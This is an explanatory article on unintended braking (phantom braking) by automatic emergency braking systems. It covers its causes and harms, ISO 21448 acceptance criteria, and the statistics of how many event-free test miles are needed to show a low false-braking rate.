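# How far road mileage can show that an automated driving system rarely brakes without cause

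## Unintended braking and why its rarity is hard to show

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. It uses radar, cameras or both, and it acts in the last seconds before an impact, when the driver has not braked or has braked too gently. Sometimes it brakes when nothing on the road requires it. This is unintended braking, which engineers also call a false positive and drivers call phantom braking. More highly automated vehicles have the same problem, but it is simplest to study in AEB.

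The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on newly registered cars since July 2024 (Betschinske and Peters, 2025, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*). In the United States, a 2024 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, will require it on all new light vehicles. A fault that appears once in tens of thousands of miles will therefore affect many drivers, so manufacturers need a way to show before sale that such faults are rarer than that. The most direct way is to drive the system on public roads and count the miles and the unintended braking events.

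### From sensor to brake

AEB software repeats the same short series of calculations many times a second. Betschinske and Peters, two engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, built a deliberately simple version in which each step is easy to see.

The chain begins with detection, in which a radar measures the distance and relative speed of whatever returns an echo, a camera supplies images, and software combines the two into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Production systems then track those objects by linking detections from one moment to the next, so that a single stray echo does not count as a car. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes such a system on a golf cart. The system accepts a radar object only after three consecutive updates, then checks the matching patch of the camera image for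 visible edges.

In the next step, path prediction, the software of Betschinske and Peters extrapolates the movement of its own car and of every detected road user five seconds ahead, using their current position, heading, turning rate, speed and acceleration. A collision check then compares the predicted paths and registers a collision prediction if the distance between two vehicles shrinks to zero within the five seconds. If that prediction persists for more than 0.3 seconds, the software moves on to the last step, the braking threshold.

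The threshold in this system is a time to collision, which in the simplest case is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. Below 1.6 seconds the car brakes moderately, and below 0.6 seconds it brakes as hard as it can. Betschinske and Peters took both values from an early commercial system from 2009. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, these times equal distances of about 22 metres and 8 metres.

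### Where the errors come in

A trigger is a road, weather or traffic condition that can set off unintended braking. Some triggers affect how the system detects objects. Toyota's owner's manual for the Kluger, a sport utility vehicle, warns of needless activation under low bridges and where there is a metal object on the road. Both can return a strong radar echo without being in the car's way. The American rule includes a test in which a car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, because NHTSA considers such plates "a known engineering challenge for some sensing technologies".

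Cameras have their own causes of false detections. In the golf cart's daytime recordings, about 77% of the image patches that the camera check confirmed as obstacles contained one. In the evening, 27% did, and Akula and colleagues attributed the drop to street lighting and reflective surfaces.

A system can also brake without cause because it misjudges where a real object is. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added AEB to a simulated self-driving car and found that an early version braked without cause in 29 of 46 sampled runs in which nothing had gone wrong. The main trigger was cars parked along the curb. The software drew a rectangle around each car in the image, and for a car seen at an angle, the rectangle's lower corners extended beyond the wheels into the lane.

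Path prediction can fail even when the radar has correctly located a real object. Toyota's manual lists the example of a guard rail at the entrance to a curve. The software extrapolates the car's path straight ahead, through the rail, because it has no information that the driver is about to steer.

Shadows can also trigger a related function, the braking meant for trucks drifting off the road. Bendix, a truck brake maker, warns that its Wingman Fusion system may misidentify high-contrast shadows or skid marks as lane lines and brake as a result.

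### Fewer false alarms, more missed obstacles

Requiring stronger evidence before the system brakes reduces unintended braking, but it also removes some of the braking that would have prevented a crash.

The camera check on the golf cart shows the trade-off between missed obstacles and false confirmations. Akula and colleagues tested it on 317 image patches, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. When the check required edges in 2.5% of the pixels, it missed one obstacle and wrongly confirmed 80 empty patches. When it required 8%, the false confirmations fell to 24 and the misses rose to 29. The team kept the lenient setting, and the cart then braked in all three staged runs in which the objects stood outside its path. The exact figures do not transfer to cars on motorways, because the vehicle was a golf cart travelling at 20 to 30 km/h and one person labelled all the patches.

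Hiratsuka and colleagues compared braking thresholds for a simulated car that brakes when the deceleration needed to avoid an obstacle exceeds a set value. They did this by replay, which means running the software on recorded sensor data without its output affecting the vehicle. When they lowered the threshold from 4 to 2 metres per second squared, braking began at least a second before impact in 31 of 41 front collisions, up from 29. Braking also occurred in 23 of 62 incident-free runs, up from 17. The change therefore added two timely interventions and six runs with false alarms, in a sample where two in five runs ended in a collision. Almost no real driving ends in a collision, so the same change on real roads would cause far more false alarms for each crash prevented.

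With the chosen setting active in the simulator, the car was at fault for a collision in 11 of 150 scenes on average, down from 34. The number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25 in the first of two runs. Those counts do not separate needless braking from justified braking that still got the car hit. The scoring also gave no direct penalty for being hit from behind, which favors a system that is quick to brake.

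According to *Vision Zero* (2019), manufacturers of production cars tune automatic emergency braking (AEB) for an extremely small rate of false positives and accept more missed detections in return. The same work describes AEB as active only at low speed, because a false alarm is more dangerous at high speed. A requirement for AEB to activate at speeds up to 90 mph would rule out that restriction. NHTSA describes the requirement in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026. The agency also proposes to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and asks for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

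### What harm it does

The most serious risk of unintended braking is a collision from behind, because the following driver has no reason to expect a sudden stop. In April 2024 the US regulator, NHTSA, upgraded an investigation into Honda CR-V and Accord cars, in which it had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to inadvertent braking. The insurance news outlet Carrier Management (2024) put the fleet at around 3 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, which opened the engineering analysis in a second investigation, into the Honda Insight and Passport, lists three crashes and eight injuries for an estimated 295,125 vehicles. There has been a similar inquiry into Tesla cars. These investigations suggest that the harm is plausible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because the Honda figures rest on reports of alleged failures and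 nobody knows how many events went unreported.

Unintended braking can also injure people without a collision, by making them fall inside the vehicle. This risk is clearest on city buses, where many passengers stand. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Gong and Wang (2026) name harsh braking and reduced acceptance of the system as the results of false activations.

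Acceptance matters because a driver who no longer trusts the system may switch it off, where the vehicle allows it, and lose its protection against real collisions. *Edge-Based Collision Avoidance for Vehicles and Vulnerable Users* (2019) argues that too many false collision warnings annoy drivers, who then respond less well to later warnings or disable the system. This is a claim about likely behaviour, and the paper gives no measured rate. There is little reason to think drivers are more patient with false braking than with false warnings.

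### Hazards without a broken part

A steel plate can cause a car to brake even when its radar, camera and computer all work as intended. Car safety engineering long concentrated on faults, and its main standard for them, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when no component has failed but the design or the sensors are inadequate for the situation. It applies to emergency systems such as AEB and to driving automation at every level, from assistance with steering or speed to full automation.

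*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer follows the standard. The manufacturer specifies the function, identifies the hazards, and decides what level of remaining risk is acceptable. It then searches for what could trigger the hazards and changes the design where the risk is too high. Next, it tests the system in scenarios known to be dangerous, looks for dangerous scenarios nobody has thought of, and monitors the vehicles after sale. It can exclude a hazard from this procedure only if people can generally control it or if it does no harm. Unintended braking, one of the standard's own examples, can't be excluded because it can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither generally controllable nor harmless.

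Engineers test on the road to find unknown scenarios, because a test track contains only the triggers that somebody put there. In a field operational test, they drive the system on public roads in normal traffic and record how it behaves. Betschinske and Peters consider such tests indispensable, since neither simulation nor proving grounds fully reproduce real traffic. Betschinske and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted answer to how much of this testing is enough.

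American law does not supply one either. NHTSA considered requiring manufacturers to document that they had followed standards such as ISO 21448 to suppress false braking, but decided against it. The agency kept two track tests, which it calls "by no means comprehensive".

### What 100,000 quiet miles show

A system that brakes without cause once every 100,000 miles on average still has about a 37% chance of driving 100,000 miles without doing so. A test fleet that covers that distance without a single unintended braking therefore doesn't show that the system brakes without cause less than once per 100,000 miles.

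A system that brakes without cause once in about 33,000 miles would do so three times on average in a 100,000-mile test, and would get through the test without doing so about 5% of the time. So 100,000 event-free miles show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 33,000 miles, and even this assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate per mile. For somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year, that rate would mean a needless emergency stop roughly every three years.

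Suppose the target is one unintended braking per million miles, a round figure chosen for easy arithmetic. The test falls short of this target by a factor of thirty. At an average of 30 mph, a million miles take about 33,000 hours, during which software that repeats its collision check 25 times a second makes about three billion checks. Successive checks are not independent, and the rule that a prediction must persist filters out many brief errors, but to meet the target the system can still average only one false stop in those three billion checks.

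### Three meanings of "rare"

Calling a braking system safe can mean that unintended braking is rare, that crashes with injuries are rare, or that fatal crashes are rare. The average distances between these events differ enormously. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 574,000 injuries and 1,798 deaths. Americans drove a little over three trillion miles that year, so there was very roughly one rear-end crash per 1.5 million miles, one injury per 5 or 6 million miles and one death per 1.8 billion miles. These figures cover rear-end crashes from every cause, nearly all of them with a human in control. The injury and death figures count people, so crashes that injure or kill someone are somewhat rarer.

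Driving 100,000 miles without a death shows almost nothing about a fleet's death rate, because an ordinary human driver would almost certainly have done the same.

A low injury rate also does not show that a system rarely brakes without cause. If a system brakes without cause once in 10,000 miles, and one in a thousand of those events injures somebody, it would cause one injury per 10 million miles. That injury rate might look acceptable, although the system brakes needlessly a hundred times as often as the target allows. A low rate of unintended braking is slightly better evidence about crashes, because it limits how many crashes such braking can cause. But it does not measure the crashes that the system fails to prevent, so even a car with its AEB disconnected would pass any test for unintended braking.

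Estimating injuries from braking events also requires knowing what share of unintended brakings injure someone. That share depends on speed, on how hard and how long the car brakes, and on how closely the vehicle behind is following. A test with no unintended braking provides no data on this share.

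## Setting the rate that would be acceptable

A fleet that drives 300,000 miles without an unintended braking has shown, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one per 100,000 miles. That is enough if people are willing to tolerate one per 100,000 miles, but if they accept only one per 2 million, the fleet has covered a twentieth of the distance it needs.

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target. It defines an acceptance criterion as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk" and gives one accident per X km as an example. The validation target is the test result that a manufacturer uses to argue that the system meets the criterion, such as a run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. Nobody can work out Y before choosing X, and the standard leaves X open. Putze, Westhofen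 and colleagues (2023) observe in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard's binding clauses do not require a number, although its examples rely heavily on numerical criteria.

### Rear-end collisions as a benchmark

Annex C of the standard, which is guidance, gives a worked example for AEB in which the system may brake without cause no more often than people cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the manufacturer divides the miles all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. The result, the average distance between collisions, becomes the shortest tolerable distance between unintended brakings.

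Based on American figures, that distance was very roughly 1.5 million miles in 2019 and somewhat longer in 2023. NHTSA estimated 1,748,481 police-reported rear-end crashes in 2023. *Quick Facts 2024*, a summary of US road statistics, lists 41,025 deaths for that year and a rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, which together imply about 3.26 trillion miles of driving. That makes one rear-end crash per 1.86 million miles. This rate needs no adjustment for the two vehicles in each crash, because normally only one of them is hit from behind, and unintended braking puts a car in that position.

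The mileage and the crash count are both uncertain. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO suggests using the highest plausible mileage and the lowest plausible number of crashes, so that any error makes the target stricter. If the true mileage could be 2% higher and the crash count 5% lower, the benchmark rises to 2 million miles.

Using police reports is cautious for the same reason. The US National Safety Council (NSC) put the number of crashes of all kinds in 2024 at 13.1 million, including unreported ones, which is about twice NHTSA's count of 6.18 million. If rear-end crashes go unreported as often as others, people have one about every 900,000 miles. Counting the unreported crashes would roughly double the acceptable rate of needless braking, only because people have more minor crashes than the police record.

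The example also includes two adjustments, a safety factor and a correction for justified braking. The safety factor is a number greater than one that makes the target stricter than the benchmark. With a factor of 2, the system must go twice as far between unintended brakings as people go between rear-end collisions. The correction is needed because the crash statistics include many drivers who were hit from behind after braking for a good reason, such as a red light. Leaving out these crashes lowers the count and so lengthens the benchmark distance. Police records don't reliably show whether braking was justified, so the share of such crashes has to be estimated, for example by simulation. If half of the crashes followed justified braking and the safety factor were 2, the required distance would grow fourfold, to 7.4 million miles.

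| Benchmark, US figures for 2023 | Miles per event |
|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 0.9 million |
| Police-reported rear-end crashes | 1.9 million |
| Police-reported rear-end crashes that injured or killed someone | 7.0 million |
| Police-reported rear-end crashes, half removed for justified braking, safety factor of 2 | 7.4 million |
| Fatal rear-end crashes | 1.2 billion |

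The example gives too little attention to the row for injuries. As Putze and colleagues note, the standard's definition of harm covers injury to people but not damage to property. In NHTSA's count, 73% of rear-end crashes damaged only property. A manufacturer who took the definition literally would therefore start from 7 million miles instead of 1.9 million.

### Principles for choosing a benchmark

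The choice between these rows is partly a moral one. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and crash statistics can't supply those. Safety engineers have several established principles for deciding what risk is acceptable, and they lead to different acceptable rates.

Positive risk balance means that a system must prevent more harm than it causes. Betschinske and colleagues interpret the AEB example this way, since AEB exists to prevent rear-end collisions and should not cause more than it could prevent. They also point out that the example doesn't account for the rear-end collisions AEB can't prevent. If AEB prevented half of all rear-end collisions, it could cause at most that many, or one per 3.7 million miles.

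This reading is hard to reconcile with the correction for justified braking. If a car stops at a red light and the car behind runs into it, AEB in the second car might have prevented the crash, so a positive risk balance should count it. The correction removes such crashes, which makes sense when comparing how often people and machines brake needlessly. A manufacturer should probably decide which comparison it is making before applying the correction.

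Another principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as those already in use. The benchmark can then be the acceptance criterion of a comparable established system, possibly without any use of crash statistics. If an accepted earlier AEB had a limit of one unintended braking per 3 million miles, the new one must meet that limit, although the crash figures would permit one per 1.9 million miles. If the earlier limit was one per 300,000 miles, the new system may brake without cause that often too.

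Under the ALARP principle, the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, so the acceptable rate depends on what engineers can still improve. Suppose a system brakes without cause once in 2 million miles and a cheap software change would reduce that to once in 4 million. The manufacturer would have to make the change even if the original rate already satisfied every other principle. But any real obstacles the system would then miss count against the change, so the lowest achievable rate of unintended braking is not necessarily the right one.

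The strictest candidate that Betschinske and colleagues mention is "effectively no fleet incidents". For a million cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year for ten years, this literally means less than one incident in 120 billion miles, which is far more than any road test could cover.

Even a well-chosen target has limited use. The standard's 2019 forerunner (ISO, 2019), which the 2022 edition replaced, describes the target as a theoretical aid for deciding whether to release a product. If a false alarm then occurs in a customer's car, the manufacturer still has to judge separately whether to act on it.

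### From tolerable harm to tolerable braking

The benchmark treats every unintended braking as if it were a collision. This is cautious, because often there is nobody close behind, or the driver behind stops in time. It is also expensive, since a stricter target means more test driving. Annex C therefore offers a way to work back from a tolerable rate of harm to a tolerable rate of braking, using three shares:

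- Exposure is the share of unintended brakings that happen where they could do harm, for example with another vehicle close behind.
- Controllability enters as the share of those situations in which nobody manages to prevent the collision.
- Severity is the share of those collisions that are bad enough to count as the harm in question.

The tolerable rate of unintended braking is the tolerable rate of harm divided by the product of these shares:

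**R = A ÷ (exposure × uncontrolled share × severity)**

where A is the tolerable rate of harm and R the tolerable rate of unintended braking.

Suppose people tolerate one collision per 2 million miles. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in one of every four unintended brakings, and that one in five of those ends in a collision. Every collision counts as harm, so the severity share is one. Then one unintended braking in 20 leads to a collision, so the system may brake without cause once per 100,000 miles.

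For 95% confidence, the test cars must drive about three times the tolerable distance between events without an event. Reducing the tolerable distance from 2 million miles to 100,000 therefore reduces the test distance from 6 million miles to 300,000. Ten cars averaging 30 mph for eight hours a day would need nearly seven years to drive the longer test distance and about four months to drive the shorter one.

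The acceptable rate of braking without cause is about one per 93,000 miles, whether the calculation counts all crashes or only those with injuries or deaths. Counting only crashes with injuries or deaths lowers the tolerable rate of harm from one per 1.86 million miles to one per 7 million. But only 27% of rear-end crashes injure or kill someone, so the severity share also falls from 1 to 0.27, and the two changes cancel out. The two rates match only if collisions after braking without cause injure people as often as other rear-end collisions do. That is uncertain, because a hard stop on an open road differs from a bump in a queue.

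The shorter distance has a drawback, because it allows one collision per 2 million miles, which is roughly the rate at which people already cause them. If every vehicle in the United States had a system that just met this criterion, unintended braking would cause about 1.6 million collisions a year, nearly as many as the present total of police-reported rear-end crashes. AEB would have to prevent almost all of the existing crashes just to keep the total from rising. When the benchmark applied directly to braking events, a system that just met it would have caused only about 80,000 collisions a year, at one collision per 20 events. Using the three shares removes that margin, so a manufacturer that uses them has a stronger reason to add a safety factor or to reduce the tolerable harm to what AEB can realistically offset.

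### Whether the driver behind can stop

Controllability is the hardest of the three shares to obtain from crash statistics, because police reports cover collisions but not near misses. The 2019 text gives a method for calculating it, in which ISO models two cars travelling on a straight road at the same speed. The car in front brakes for no reason, and the driver behind brakes after a delay. A computer repeats the scene many times, drawing the gap and the reaction time from distributions that ISO takes as known, and counts how many runs end in a collision and at what difference in speed.

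In a simplified case where both cars brake equally hard to a standstill, the second hits the first if the second driver's reaction time is longer than the time gap between the cars. At 50 km/h, a gap of 14 metres is about one second. A driver who takes a second and a half to react would travel about 21 metres before braking, 7 metres more than the gap.

How long the braking lasts matters just as much. In ISO's example, the system can brake at up to 0.9 g and cut the car's speed by as much as 50 km/h, but the braking force takes time to build up. The example's safety goal is to avoid unintended braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. At the build-up rate ISO assumes, a car loses only about 3 km/h in that time. If the brakes then released at once, a driver 14 metres behind who did not brake would take about 16 seconds to close the gap. Limiting the strength or duration of the braking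 is accordingly one of the design changes the 2019 text lists for AEB. It makes a collision less likely and less severe when the system brakes by mistake, but it also weakens the braking when there is a real obstacle.

ISO calculates a separate target for each speed limit, because the outcome of an unintended braking depends strongly on the speed at which it begins. For each limit, ISO multiplies the average distance between existing rear-end collisions by the simulated share of unintended brakings that end in one. The higher that share, the more miles the fleet has to drive.

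The result is a calculation about drivers and can't replace observations of them. It depends on where the reaction times came from. A driver following a car along an empty road probably takes longer to react than one in dense traffic, because only the driver in traffic is watching for brake lights. Reaction times from ordinary traffic could therefore make unintended braking look easier to control than it is.

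### Where the decomposition fails

Putze and colleagues found three faults in the standard's calculation. They were mainly concerned with automation that takes over the whole driving task, but the faults also affect AEB.

Their first objection is to the way the shares depend on one another. The severity share in the formula depends only on the situation having been uncontrollable, but it should also depend on what the system did and in what circumstances. Suppose a particular AEB mostly brakes without cause under low bridges on busy motorways. The share with a vehicle close behind might then be one in two, rather than the one in four for driving in general. In the worked case, this alone would change the tolerable rate from one per 100,000 miles to one per 200,000, and the collisions would also happen at higher speeds.

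The calculation also leaves out other causes of the same harm. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice sheets on a truck's roof. An automated car might follow the truck too closely because its sensors can't detect the ice well, or it might make a badly designed evasive manoeuvre once the ice falls. Both can end with ice hitting the car, so together they must stay within a single limit for that injury. Similarly, a truck may brake without cause because of its AEB or because its lane-departure function mistakes a shadow for a lane line. If the limit is one collision per 2 million miles and the two functions share it equally, each may brake without cause only once per 200,000 miles.

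The third fault is the assumption that the shares are known from field data and stay the same whatever the system does. An automated car that mostly uses motorways, or that works only behind another vehicle, will meet trucks more often than an average car. The objection is weaker for AEB because the driver chooses the route, but it still applies because the sensors and software determine where on that route the false alarms occur.

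Their replacement adds up every known route to the harm:

**P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)**

T is a trigger, B the hazardous behaviour it sets off, E the dangerous situation that follows, and H the harm. The vertical bar means "given". The sum runs over all combinations of T, B and E. It is an upper limit because overlapping cases count twice. Each term needs its own evidence, or a reason why a general figure is enough.

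The improved formula is more accurate, but it holds only if every harm comes from a combination that engineers have already identified, because the sum has no term for unknown triggers. Finding those triggers is a main purpose of road testing, so the formula can help set a target but can't replace the driving.

Betschinske and colleagues are more favourable to the original calculation. They consider it ready for use and note that it requires no knowledge of the system's internal workings. However, they caution that engineers may neglect dependencies between the shares, and that the formula ignores how uncertain each share is. They think ignoring this uncertainty may be acceptable, since many established benchmarks have no confidence limits either.

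The uncertainty can be large, however. If the true shares in the worked case were one in two and two in five, one unintended braking in five would cause a collision. After 300,000 event-free miles, the manufacturer could then rule out only collision rates above one per 500,000 miles, four times the tolerable rate. The 95% confidence would still be correct for the braking events, but it would not account for the error in the shares.

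### The same method for Indian trucks

A benchmark from American traffic does not apply to other countries or vehicles. *Mileage Accumulation Target Identification for Autonomous Emergency Braking System Validation* (Koralla, Ravjani and colleagues, 2026) uses the ISO 21448 method for medium and heavy trucks in India. Koralla and colleagues combine accident statistics from the transport ministry with RASSI, a database of Indian road accidents, to find how often these trucks have the frontal collisions that AEB should mitigate. They then adjust this base rate for the probability of hazardous behaviour, controllability and severity, and convert the result into a test distance at a chosen confidence level.

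The difference between their base rate and the one in Annex C matters more for trucks than for cars. A truck's frontal collisions mostly harm people in front of it, while unintended braking endangers those behind. Comparing the two is a positive risk balance in the plain sense, because it weighs harm prevented against harm caused. However, one group of road users may bear a risk for the benefit of another, and a single rate does not show this.

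Koralla and colleagues derive mileage requirements from both accident reduction and fatality reduction. In the American figures for 2023, the base rates for the two would differ by a factor of about 650. A severity share can make the two results agree, as it did for injuries, but for fatal crashes the share must be very small, and a small error in it has a large effect on the required mileage.

### One unintended braking per million miles

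The illustrative target is one unintended braking per million miles. The worked case with the three shares would allow ten times that rate, and the direct comparison with police-reported rear-end crashes would allow a little over half of it.

Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience one such event about every 83 years. If every vehicle in the United States just met the target, they would brake needlessly more than 3 million times a year. If one in 20 of those events caused a collision, there would be about 160,000 collisions a year, equal to 9% of the rear-end crashes that the police now record. AEB would have to prevent more crashes than it caused to reduce the total.

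## Calculating the distance to be driven

To show at 95% confidence that a system brakes without cause less than once per million miles, test cars have to drive 3 million miles without any such braking. The calculation uses the target rate, the confidence level, and an assumption about how these events are spread over the miles.

### The Poisson model

The earlier figures for a 100,000-mile test relied on the usual assumption, the Poisson model. Betschinske and colleagues adopt it in line with ISO 21448 and list its implications. Two events practically never happen at the same moment. The expected number of events is proportional to the distance, so 2 million miles bring twice as many as 1 million on average. One event makes the next neither more nor less likely. Real driving can break these conditions, for example when a test route crosses the same steel plate every day, but the model is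 a reasonable starting point.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA derive the model from the way control software repeats the same calculation many times a second. Each repetition has a small probability p of going wrong. The probability that n repetitions all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is tiny and n is large, this is almost exactly e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is about 2.718 and np is the average number of errors in n repetitions.

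Suppose a braking system exactly meets the target of one unintended braking per million miles. Over a million miles it makes about three billion checks and gets one wrong on average, so np is 1. The chance of no unintended braking is e⁻¹, or 37%. Over 2 million miles the chance falls to 14%, and over 3 million to 5%.

Successive checks are not independent, because the scene barely changes between them. But the result doesn't depend on counting checks. Dividing the road into a million separate miles, each with a one-in-a-million chance of unintended braking, also gives 37%.

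### From confidence level to miles

The test has a simple rule, which is that the system passes if it covers the distance D without an unintended braking. If R is the target rate, a system exactly at the target passes with probability e⁻ᴿᴰ, and any worse system has a smaller chance. The manufacturer chooses D so that this probability equals the risk it is prepared to take of passing a system that is too bad. That risk is one minus the confidence level C, so e⁻ᴿᴰ = 1 − C. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the event-free distance:

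**D = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R**

At 95% confidence, 1 − C is 0.05, and its natural logarithm is −3.0. Dividing 3.0 by one per million miles gives 3.0 million miles.

Because the factor at 95% is close to 3, statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 3/n. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial. If none of 1,500 patients had a side effect, the limit is 3 in 1,500, or one in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It also notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

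A car that has driven 3,000 miles without an unintended braking has an upper limit of one per 1,000 miles, even if its true rate is one per 10 million. The limit is high because the drive was short, so reading it as an estimate could greatly overstate how often the car brakes without cause.

The table applies the formula to the target of one unintended braking per million miles. The last column assumes ten test cars that each average 30 mph for eight hours every day of the year.

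| Confidence level | Event-free miles | Hours at 30 mph | Years for ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 million | 23,000 | 0.8 |
| 63% | 1.0 million | 33,000 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.3 million | 77,000 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 3.0 million | 100,000 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 million | 154,000 | 5.3 |

Each tenfold reduction in the risk of passing a bad system adds 2.3 million miles. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% therefore doubles the distance, and raising it to 99.9% would add another 2.3 million miles. The target rate has a stronger effect, because a rate ten times lower requires ten times the distance at every confidence level.

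Using more cars shortens the calendar time. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that if the failure rate is constant, one machine running for 1,000 hours is equivalent to ten running for 100 hours each. A hundred cars could therefore finish the 3 million miles in about four months. This assumes that all the cars have the same rate of unintended braking, and four months might not include a winter.

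### What 95% confidence means

A system that brakes without cause once per million miles on average has a 5% chance of passing the 3-million-mile test. The 95% refers only to the chance that such a system fails, so a system that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to meet the target.

In a hypothetical group of 100 systems that all take the test, 90 brake without cause once per 900,000 miles, slightly worse than the target, and the other ten do so once per 10 million miles. About three of the 90 would pass by luck, along with about seven of the ten better systems. Roughly three in ten of the systems that passed would then be worse than the target. If all 100 braked without cause once per 900,000 miles, three or four would still pass, and all of those would be worse than the target.

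The probability that a system that passed is good therefore depends on how common good systems were to begin with, which the test doesn't measure. NIST explains that in classical statistics the true rate is a fixed but unknown number, so strictly speaking it has no probability. The confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit when repeated. Betschinske and colleagues likewise warn that passing does not show how good the system actually is.

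Passing the test is still useful evidence. In the example, a good system is about 20 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so anyone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be fairly confident after a pass that the system is good. But to turn that ratio into a probability, a manufacturer has to state what it believed before the test and why.

The 95% confidence level also accounts only for random sampling error. If the test roads have fewer low bridges than the roads customers use, the true risk of approving a bad system can be much higher than 5%.

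### Which confidence level to use

ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues give the level in the standard's AEB example as 67% and write that using 99% instead would increase the distance by a factor of 4.6. But going from 67% to 99% increases the distance by a factor of only about 4.2, while going from 63% gives 4.6. The example therefore probably uses 63%, the level at which the logarithm in the formula is −1 and the event-free distance equals the average distance between events at the target rate.

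At 63% confidence, a system exactly at the target passes more than a third of the time. A system twice as bad still passes about one time in seven, compared with one time in 400 at 95% confidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, report that carmakers sometimes use an even lower level, 50%, for vehicle components. At that level, a system exactly at the target has an even chance of passing.

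A low confidence level might be defensible if the target already contains a large margin, as it does when every unintended braking counts as a collision. But a manufacturer that has used the three shares to relax its target would relax the same requirement again by choosing 63% confidence. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who openly proposes lowering confidence to save test miles. They think that doing so without a good reason could count as negligence, and that it conflicts with the principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable.

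### Good systems that fail

A system that exactly meets the target has a 95% chance of failing the 3-million-mile test. This strictness protects against bad systems, but it also fails many that are better than required. A system twice as good as the target, which brakes without cause once per 2 million miles, passes only 22% of the time, and one ten times better passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system has to be about 58 times better than the target, with one unintended braking per 58 million miles, or one in nearly 5,000 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

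The test's power is the chance that a system better than the target passes. A higher confidence level reduces this chance. At 99% confidence, a system must be about 90 times better than the target to pass 95% of the time, compared with about 20 times at 63% confidence.

A manufacturer can increase the test's power by driving further and allowing some unintended brakings. If x is the number of events expected at the target rate, the probability of none is e⁻ˣ and the probability of exactly one is x times e⁻ˣ. A test that allows one event must therefore be long enough that (1 + x)e⁻ˣ is 0.05. This gives x = 4.74, so the test must cover 4.74 million miles. NIST lists these factors for up to 20 events. The table below uses its distances for 95% confidence, with the power calculated from the Poisson model.

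| Unintended brakings allowed | Miles | Years for ten cars | Passes if twice as good as the target | Passes if ten times as good | How much better it must be to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.4 | 22% | 74% | 58 times |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 5.4 | 31% | 92% | 13 times |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 7.2 | 39% | 97% | 7.7 times |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 8.8 | 46% | 99% | 5.7 times |
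| 10 | 17.0 million | 19 | 77% | over 99.9% | 2.7 times |

In every row, a system exactly at the target passes 5% of the time. The longer tests are no easier for bad systems to pass, but they are much easier for good ones. Allowing the first event helps most for the added distance, since 58% more driving reduces how much better than the target a system must be to pass reliably from 58 times to 13 times.

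NIST calls the short tests less fair to the supplier and recommends raising the number of allowed failures until the test would become unacceptably long. The manufacturer has to fix this number before the test begins, because extending a test after an unlucky event gives a bad system another chance to pass.

Kalra and Paddock argue that rejecting a safe vehicle harms more than its manufacturer when it delays a technology that would have prevented crashes. Engineers who want to pass a zero-event test could also make AEB less sensitive, and it would then miss more real obstacles. A test with low statistical power encourages this, because even a system that brakes without cause half as often as the requirement allows has only a 22% chance of passing.

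### Deaths, injuries and crashes

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to fully self-driving cars in 2016, when developers were presenting their test mileage to the US Congress. Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the death rate is below about one per 430,000 miles, a limit more than 200 times the human rate.

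"Driving to Safety" uses the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse than this, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths during the test, and driving that far wouldn't show that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

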